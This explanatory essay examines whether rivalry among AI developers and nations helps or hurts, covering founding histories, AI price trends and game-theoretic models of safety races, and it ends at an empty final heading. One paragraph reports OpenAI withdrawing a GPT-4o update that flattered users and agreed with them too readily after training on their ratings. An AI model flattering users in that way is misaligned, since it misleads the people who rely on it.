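# Is competition in AI beneficial? Rivalry between firms and nations, and the fear of concentrated control

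## Who is competing to build advanced AI, and why did the rivals enter?

Companies are competing with one another to build the most capable AI, and so are governments. Supporters say this competition lowers prices, speeds up progress, and keeps any single party from controlling the technology. Critics say that rivals under pressure neglect safety, and that commercial competition easily becomes competition between states. Only a few companies compete at the highest level, nearly all in the United States and China, and several were founded because their founders feared what another company would do.

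A *model* is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. AGI might lead to superintelligence through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI. If that works well, a small lead could widen quickly, because the leading developer's own models would be the best researchers.

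People care so much about who builds advanced AI first because the winner could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overrule every rival. Winning a race is one way to reach *concentrated control*, in which one person, firm or government directs the most capable AI and others cannot check it. A government could also reach it by merging its country's developers into a single project. *Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, work against concentrated control because their developers cannot take them back, though running a large one still requires expensive hardware.

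### The field in December 2026

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lead the competition to build advanced AI. Google, with its AI laboratory DeepMind, is close behind. Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, are further back. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models that are some months behind the leading American ones.

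The ranking of AI companies has changed before. Google developed the technology underlying today's chatbots but let others turn it into products first, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). Google then caught up and led by some measures, but it had fallen behind again by August 2026.

Counting the competitors probably overstates how many are independent, because some have invested in others. Microsoft and Amazon are each large investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Siegler, while keeping their own model-building teams, and the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they can accept others taking the lead. Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it. Fortune (2023) listed Google, Amazon and Salesforce among the companies that had put billions into Anthropic.

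Chinese developers are the newest to reach this level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dated the change to the start of 2025, when DeepSeek's models caused alarm in Washington. Until then, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, three to five companies could produce frontier models, and all were American. DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match their engineering, which worried him.

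### Firms and nations

Amodei was worried about a different kind of rivalry from the one between his company and OpenAI. Two American developers answer to the same courts and legislature, so one law can bind both, and a customer who dislikes one can go to the other. No comparable authority governs the United States and China, which compete for military as well as commercial advantage. An argument that works for one rivalry may therefore fail for the other. Cheaper chatbots, for example, are a decent reason to want several firms in the market but not much of a reason to want two armed states hurrying towards superintelligence.

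Some people favour one rivalry, between firms or between nations, while trying to restrain the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would slow the leading companies and ease the race between them, with outside evaluators placed inside the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve AI. He rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan would keep the American lead over China and US export controls on advanced chips, while the two countries coordinate on safety.

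OpenAI has endorsed competition both between firms and between nations. In a blog post written during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI (2024) praised "free market competition" and called it critical that the United States remain the global leader in AI. Someone could also coherently hold the reverse of Amodei's position, wanting dozens of firms to compete for customers while governments agree not to race each other.

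### OpenAI, a rival to Google

In 2015 the company that worried people was Google, which a year earlier had bought DeepMind, a London start-up led by Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk knew DeepMind well and had invested in it early, according to Axios' *Elon Musk teases new AI project* (2023). He later testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page. In Musk's telling, Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity so long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk wanted "the opposite of Google", which he took to be an open-source nonprofit, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

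That testimony came eleven years after the fact, from a man suing his former partners. The founders' emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, are better evidence of what they thought at the time. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

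A month later Altman said that "the distributed version of the future" seemed safest. He also proposed that a foundation own the technology, and that five people (himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology founders) decide how to use it for the good of the world where that was not obvious. Musk replied that he agreed on everything, and neither man seems to have seen any tension between a distributed future and giving five people that role.

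OpenAI launched that December. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, explained the theory behind it in answers he drafted for a magazine in March 2016: if many agents have about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check." This balance-of-power argument depends on capabilities being roughly equal. In January, an outside correspondent, whose name is concealed in the released emails, had already warned Musk that giving AI research away might raise the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, took the worry to be about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI capability, in which someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use the published work to build an unsafe system before anyone else could respond. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "Open" meant sharing the benefits and not necessarily the science.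 Musk answered "Yup", so within a month of the launch the founders privately regarded openness as temporary.

The new laboratory also started a bidding war. On launch day Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later said the raise was $100,000 and came the day after the launch. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people.

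### The quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders started it because they feared someone else's lead in AI, but by 2017 they were planning to take the lead themselves. They had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than a charity could pay for. In an email that OpenAI has since published, Sutskever guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train models, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

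National rivalry was also a factor. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some later date.

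According to OpenAI, Musk then asked for a majority of the for-profit's shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote in an email of 13 September that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors and the other founders three, and the board would grow to about sixteen, leaving him a quarter of the votes. But adding a director would need the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked the growth that was supposed to dilute him, a possibility the email does not discuss.

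A week later, Sutskever and Brockman backed out in an email to Musk and Altman titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it made a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit.

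OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish on its blog, and it published them to embarrass an opponent in court, so the selection deserves some suspicion. But the "dictatorship" passage is hard to dismiss as public relations, because its writers sent it privately to the man they were accusing and criticised themselves in the same message. I take it as good evidence that the fear was sincere.

Musk left the board in February 2018 after telling the others that OpenAI faced "certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Musk eventually sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared plan to keep OpenAI a charity. At the 2026 trial in Oakland, Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI "under the control of any one person" (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury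 took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed those claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. The remaining claims mostly concerned competition law, including one that OpenAI and Microsoft had discouraged investors from backing rivals. The judge doubted those claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, to which Musk's own company contributes. A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI goes to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

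### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei's account of Anthropic's founding centers on a different fear, that OpenAI would not build AI carefully enough. He was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left at the end of 2020, and he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group had noticed early how reliably models improved with more computation and data, and expected this to continue even when a model cost $10 billion to train. They thought such important technology had to be built carefully, he said, and "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". Business Today (2026) reported that in June 2026 he asked why one should argue "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Daniela Amodei described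 the departure more gently, as "running towards something versus running away from something".

The founders of OpenAI worried mainly about who would control AGI, and the founders of Anthropic mainly about how carefully people would build it. Amodei also worries about control. In February 2026 he said that power in the industry was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*), a process that has benefited him.

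He justifies entering the competition with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals each put more effort into safety because customers, recruits or regulators reward it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says the method works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

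Musk's return was quicker and harder to reconcile with his warnings. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The following month he announced his own AI project, "TruthGPT", according to CMSWire. He again cited someone else's dominance as his reason. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Third Horse’ in Google-Microsoft AI Race* quotes him as saying "I think I will create a third option", since OpenAI was tied to Microsoft and DeepMind was part of Google. In July he unveiled xAI, with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe" and staff who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere, McBride (2023) reported. Three years later he testified that keeping AI from "killing us all" meant keeping it away from anyone trying to make money on it. He then acknowledged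 that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

### The puzzle of the worried entrant

Each of these founders added a competitor while trying to reduce a danger. That looks reasonable if AI was coming anyway, as Altman assumed in 2015, because one more careful entrant might change who leads without much changing whether anyone builds advanced AI. Anthropic's early history gives some support to Altman's premise. Amodei says the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly so as not to "kick off a race", but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT started one anyway.

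Each new laboratory assumed that its rivals would move at the same speed whether or not it joined them. That assumption gets weaker as more people act on it, because each new laboratory competed for the same researchers, bought more computers and put more pressure on the others to move quickly. Nobody can know how much slower the decade's progress would have been without OpenAI or Anthropic.

Whether a new entrant helps also depends on which danger is at issue. Another capable rival helps prevent one party from controlling the technology, almost regardless of its founders' motives. But it also makes developers more likely to move too fast to build safely, unless its example improves the others' conduct by more than the added competition hurries them.

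## What do users and the economy gain when AI developers compete?

Each new AI laboratory adds to the rush, and the argument for accepting this is mostly the ordinary economic case for competition. A developer without rivals can charge well above its costs because its customers have nowhere else to go. It can also shelve a good idea that would undercut a product it already sells. Rivals make both harder. They also sell different products and try different lines of research, so one firm's wrong choice does not hold up everyone else.

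This is an argument for rivalry between firms, and Chinese developers count here simply as more sellers.

### How far prices have fallen

Developers usually charge businesses by the *token*, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. The average price of a token is a poor measure of progress because the models keep improving. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers, customers paid fairly steady prices in 2025, about $1 per million tokens they sent and $2 to $4 per million they received (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). But by the end of the year they were buying much better models. Researchers therefore track the price of reaching a fixed level of capability, usually a score on a standard test.

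Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ enormously. Demirer and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on which of six tests it used. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), gives a much lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The lowest comes from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The brief's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year.

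Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach and colleagues priced a whole test instead of a token. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so a lower price per token does not always make an answer cheaper. Their data also start in April 2024, a year after Epoch's, and so miss early price falls that may have been unusually fast. The OECD's index covers the whole market, which probably explains why it moves more slowly than the price of the cheapest model at a given level of performance. The estimate of 5 to 10 times is probably the best of these for someone who wants to know what a job will cost, because it includes all the tokens the job uses.

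Bills have not fallen in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are bigger and reason for longer. The OECD similarly notes that *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task. A business can save a great deal if it accepts last year's quality, but may well pay more if it always buys the best.

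### How much of the fall is due to rivalry?

Prices can fall without competition. A monopolist whose costs drop tenfold will usually cut its price somewhat, so the figures above do not show that rivalry caused prices to fall.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling AI prices. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The researchers therefore treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress, and any extra fall in closed-model prices as the effect of competition on profit margins. They then divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices. The remainder, mostly better software and methods, cut prices about threefold a year, more than either cheaper hardware or thinner margins did.

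This method probably understates the effect of competition because it counts only the reduction in profit margins. If a developer finds a cheaper way to run its models because a competitor is undercutting it, the method counts the saving as technical progress. The full effect can't be measured directly, since there is no otherwise identical world with only one AI developer to compare with ours.

Sellers' pricing provides more direct evidence. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, sellers changed the price of open-weight models in 10.5% of weeks, against 0.9% for closed ones. Fourteen open-weight models each had at least ten companies selling access to them. Closed models mostly kept their launch price for as long as they were sold, and the next version often arrived at about the same price but performed better. The leading developers therefore seem to compete mainly on quality,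 while sellers of open-weight models compete on price.

Cheap AI models put some pressure on the prices of expensive ones. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model in which the users who value AI least move to a cheap open alternative, those who value it most stay with the premium product, and the premium seller does best by cutting prices for the people in between. The article also interprets current pricing as a sign that developers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, investors are paying for part of what users now save, and the developers that survive may later try to recover that money.

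### A worked example

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo completed 65.4% of the software tasks in an internal test, at an average cost of $1.41 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. Opus cost about ten times as much per task and took about three and a half times as long, according to Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026).

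Suppose a try costs roughly 1 unit with Ergo and 10 with Opus, and the user repeats each task until it succeeds. If a model's chance of success is the same on every try, the average number of tries is 1 divided by that chance. A solved task then costs 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5 units, with Ergo, and 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 11.8 units, with Opus.

Failures also cost money, because someone has to notice them and clean up. Ergo fails about 0.54 times for each success and Opus about 0.18 times. If a failure costs *F* units, the totals become 1.5 + 0.54*F* for Ergo and 11.8 + 0.18*F* for Opus, which are equal when *F* is about 28. At $1.41 a unit, that is about $40, perhaps half an hour of a well-paid engineer's time. Opus is cheaper for any job where a failure costs more than that.

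The user does best when both models are available. If Ergo tries every task first and Opus gets only the failures, the average cost is 1 + 0.35 × 10, or 4.5 units per task. Assuming Opus can solve everything Ergo can, this still completes 85% of the tasks, at less than half the cost of using Opus for all of them. It works only if someone can spot Ergo's failures cheaply, for example by running automatic tests on the code. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) want whole systems to work in roughly this way, with a "router" that sends each query to the most suitable of many models. Several of them work for Martian, which sells routing, so they have an interest in the idea, but the calculation above doesn't depend on their work.

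Some tasks are beyond Ergo, and repeating them wastes money. Ergo scored 20.5% on Amazon's test of very long tasks and Opus scored 60.1%, but Ergo was slightly ahead on DeepSWE, a public coding test. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran one real job once on each model, turning a podcast transcript into notes and links. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, a much smaller gap than tenfold. Opus found 32 verified links and Ergo found 20, and Bien thought the better work was worth the extra money.

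Anyone with the hardware can now download Ergo, which also beat the two leading companies' previous generation of closed models on Amazon's software test. GPT-5.5 scored 55.3% on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 40.8%.

### Market shares and switching

Ramp, a business payments company, tracks which AI developers its customers pay. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time, with 34.4% of businesses paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). By August Anthropic's share was 43.8%, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported. These figures count how many firms pay a developer, not how much they spend, and they are heavily skewed towards American companies, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* pointed out.

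The leading developer changes even faster on OpenRouter, whose users are mostly app developers and start-ups. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's share peaked at half of all usage in early 2025. Google had just over 40% by mid-year, and xAI took a large share from both after August. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had been on the market that February.

Some businesses do switch AI suppliers, and many use more than one. Ramp found that 52% of the businesses paying either Anthropic or OpenAI paid both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. But *Anthropic's breakout month*, also from Ramp, put cancellations at about 4% of customers a month for both companies, and ruled out OpenAI cancellations as the reason for Anthropic's growth. Still, if that rate holds steady, each company would lose nearly 40% of its current customers over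 a year, so neither has a captive market.

Customers can be free to switch models and still do most of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models gave more than 90% of their use to a single model. Price alone doesn't determine which model customers choose. Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, yet had only a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. The tests may miss things that customers care about, or customers may want a familiar brand, better support or stronger privacy.

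The range of choice has grown. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and the number of models rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. This variety is useful because people want different things. On OpenRouter, programmers used models close to the best available, while translators used much weaker ones. But most of the new developers release open-weight models. The number of closed developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April 2025 to the end of that year.

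### More research bets, up to a point

Google was slow to turn its AI research into products. It had a very profitable search business to protect, and newcomers did not. If Google had been the only company able to build on that research, chatbots might well have come later.

Rivals sometimes pursue the same idea, however. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the release mattered even though OpenAI kept its methods quiet, because it showed competitors that the approach worked. Competitors redirected their efforts towards it, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months after o1. Users quickly got a second supplier, but several companies were now spending money on the same idea, and OpenAI had only a few months to profit from having gone first.

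Economists have long asked whether too much competition can reduce innovation. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, gives the best-known answer. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profits after innovating and its profits before. When two firms are level, stronger competition lowers their current profits, so both try harder to get ahead. When one firm is far behind, stronger competition lowers the profits it would earn by catching up, so it tries less. As competition increases, industries more often have a clear leader and a follower with little incentive to innovate. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and later falls. Aghion and his co-authors found this pattern in the patents of firms listed in Britain between 1973 and 1994.

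The leading AI developers seem to fit the case in which firms are level. Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reasons to outdo each other, and thin profits do not seem to have discouraged investment. The OECD cites $400 billion of capital spending by the five largest US technology firms in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Still, nobody has measured where AI sits on the curve, and the curve itself is in doubt, because Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship instead.

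### Why the market could narrow

Training a leading model requires heavy spending before it brings in any revenue, while serving each additional customer costs relatively little. As a hypothetical example, suppose each developer must spend $10 billion to train a new generation of models, and the whole industry earns $60 billion from those models after paying to run them. At most six equal firms can break even. If training rises to $30 billion and earnings to $90 billion, only three can. Price competition makes breaking even harder because it reduces the earnings available to cover training.

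Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), but they expected economies of scale and the ability of one general model to serve many markets to push the market towards fewer firms. They also worried about *vertical integration*, in which one company owns several stages of production.

Arbel and Tokson are more doubtful that any developer can keep a lasting lead. A social network is more valuable when your friends are on it, but a language model works about as well no matter who else uses it, and customers increasingly treat models as interchangeable. The turnover in market shares supports them so far, though it would be much weaker evidence if rapid recursive self-improvement began. Arbel and Tokson think that even then, diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity would probably let others catch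 up, but they accept that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages will emerge.

The markets for the chips and cloud computing that AI models run on are already concentrated. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 74% of cloud computing. These three companies also fund AI developers while competing with them. Amazon can give away a model's weights and still profit by selling computing, a business that independent developers don't have. Clouds also compete little on the price of closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that the same model had nearly the same price on every cloud, which they attribute to contracts with the developer.

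In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity or a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exert control. The developers had committed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, limit other firms' access to computing power and engineers, and give investors sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

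Regulators have since been more willing to act on how companies distribute AI than on their stakes in AI developers. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, having reached similar conclusions about Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic the year before. The same month, in its case about Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments. But in September 2025 the judge in that case barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, and in December the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. These cases matter even while prices are falling, because a developer with an excellent model still needs a way to reach people.

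### Competing on the wrong qualities

Competition gives people more of whatever they respond to when choosing a product, which is not always good for them. A business that buys a coding tool can count how often it fails, but someone who chats with a model every evening mostly notices whether the conversation was pleasant. A developer that needs daily users therefore has a reason to make its chatbot flattering and hard to stop using.

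In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it agreed with users and praised them too readily. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A monopolist could have made the same mistake, but competition makes it harder to correct if users prefer flattery and can get it elsewhere. OpenAI reversed this update within days, after users complained loudly. A slow increase in compulsive use would be much harder to notice, even for the users themselves.

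Businesses face a milder version of the problem. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports a warning from Ramp's economist that a developer that charges by the token earns more when customers use more tokens, even where a cheaper model would do. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget on Claude by May. But a company sees its invoice every month, and by that summer the same economist described the growing use of cheaper models as a threat to the leading developers.

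## Why might competition make developers less careful?

Critics of AI competition fear a *race to the bottom*, in which rivals each lower their safety effort because the others do. They worry most that a developer will build a model it can't control, which could hurt everyone, including its rivals, whereas a business that chooses a poor AI model mostly hurts itself.

Several groups of economists and political scientists have modelled such races and reached quite different conclusions. In some models the prospect of a worse catastrophe makes firms more careful, and in one it makes no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from what the models assume about the prize and how much speed a firm gives up by being careful.

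### An illustration with two firms

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms are developing the same advanced AI, and each chooses to be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize of 100, but only if its AI causes no catastrophe. A careful winner causes one with probability 5%, and a fast winner with probability 20%. If there is a catastrophe, each firm loses *L*, whichever firm caused it. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time.

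Suppose one firm is fast and the other careful. The fast firm wins without a catastrophe 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, which is worth 64 to it. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 17%, so the fast firm expects 64 − 0.17*L* and the careful firm expects 19 − 0.17*L*. By the same method, two careful firms expect 47.5 − 0.05*L* each, and two fast firms expect 40 − 0.2*L* each.

| Firm | Rival | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's payoff, *L* = 100 | *L* = 200 | *L* = 300 |
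|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 42.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 17% | 47 | 30 | 13 |
| Careful | Fast | 17% | 2 | −15 | −32 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 20 | 0 | −20 |

When *L* is 100, each firm does better by being fast whatever the other does. It expects 47 rather than 42.5 if the other is careful, and 20 rather than 2 if the other is fast. Both therefore race and expect 20, although each would expect 42.5 if both were careful. This situation is known as a *prisoner's dilemma*.

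When *L* is 200, a firm facing a careful rival does better by being careful too (37.5 versus 30), but a firm facing a fast rival does better by racing (0 versus −15). This is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side does best by matching the other. The game becomes a trust dilemma at *L* = 137.5. Being careful is best whatever the rival does only when *L* is above 700.

The gap between 137.5 and 700 is so wide because a developer's caution reduces the risk much less when its rival isn't cautious. Going fast raises the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points, from 5% to 17%, if the rival is careful, but by only 3 points if the rival is also going fast.

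Between those two values, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At *L* = 140, a firm would have to be about 98% sure that its rival will be careful to be careful itself. At *L* = 200 it would have to be 67% sure, and at *L* = 300 only 38%. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the confidence each firm needs, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be careful. Even at *L* = 300, both firms may race because each expects the other to, and each then expects to lose 20.

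*L* is the firm's own loss, which may be far smaller than society's. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so *L* can be very large only if the people in charge also care about their own lives or other people's.

Other set-ups produce the same three ranges. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game, also played by human participants, in which disaster strikes only the developer that took the risk. If players must commit to one policy throughout, unsafe development is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk is below about 52%, and safe development is the only stable outcome when it is above about 92%. Both are stable between those values.

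Public statements give a little evidence about which game AI companies think they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would privately want to keep going even if its competitors paused, so both men were describing a trust dilemma. They risked nothing by saying this, though, and Amodei added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. People also disagree about which of the two games describes rivalry between states, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of it.

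### Close races and what rivals know

Real developers can choose from more than two levels of care. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets each firm choose any safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. As summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), the model gives each firm a score equal to its capability minus its safety level. The firm with the highest score is certain to win, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The model also includes *enmity*, *e*, which measures how bad it is to see a rival win, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

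Suppose the leading firm is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses a safety level of *s*. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. The runner-up's expected value is almost *s* − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − *e*)*s* if it accepts defeat, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. It therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so disaster is 75% likely. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, disaster would be 50% likely.

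In this model, the danger therefore comes from close races between bitter rivals. Adding competitors increases the danger because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two firms and 83% with five. These figures depend entirely on the units in which the model measures capability and safety, so they aren't forecasts.

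Armstrong and his co-authors also found that firms may take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. That would be an argument against making laboratories more open. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the finding to two extreme assumptions: that the slightest lead wins the race, and that only the winner's AI can cause harm.

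They replaced the first assumption with a variable called *decisiveness*, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Firms that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut corners. Corner-cutting is the stronger effect when the race is very decisive. When luck matters more, the relaxing effect is usually stronger, so openness makes the race safer. AI development involves a lot of luck, so the less decisive case is probably more realistic, at least until recursive self-improvement makes small leads grow.

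The total risk rises if we drop the second assumption and suppose that the losers' systems can also cause a disaster, because firms that are behind cut more corners and every firm is tempted to rely on the others' safety work.

Decisiveness also matters a great deal in the two-firm example. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 60% of the time instead of 80%, being careful would be the best reply to a careful rival whenever *L* was above about 6, down from 137.5. If *L* was above about 33, being careful would be best whatever the rival did.

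### More firms, more resources

A larger number of firms could be dangerous because more money and computing power go into AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that it can be dangerous even if total resources stay the same. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

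They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, yet firms still race, as both do in the example at *L* = 300. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

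The critical size also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer or more dangerous. AGI comes sooner either way, but below the critical size firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make it safer, and above that size they don't. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and safer in a crowded one. We can't tell from the model which of these the real industry is, since nobody knows the size of the prize or of the risk.

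### Deploying at an expected loss

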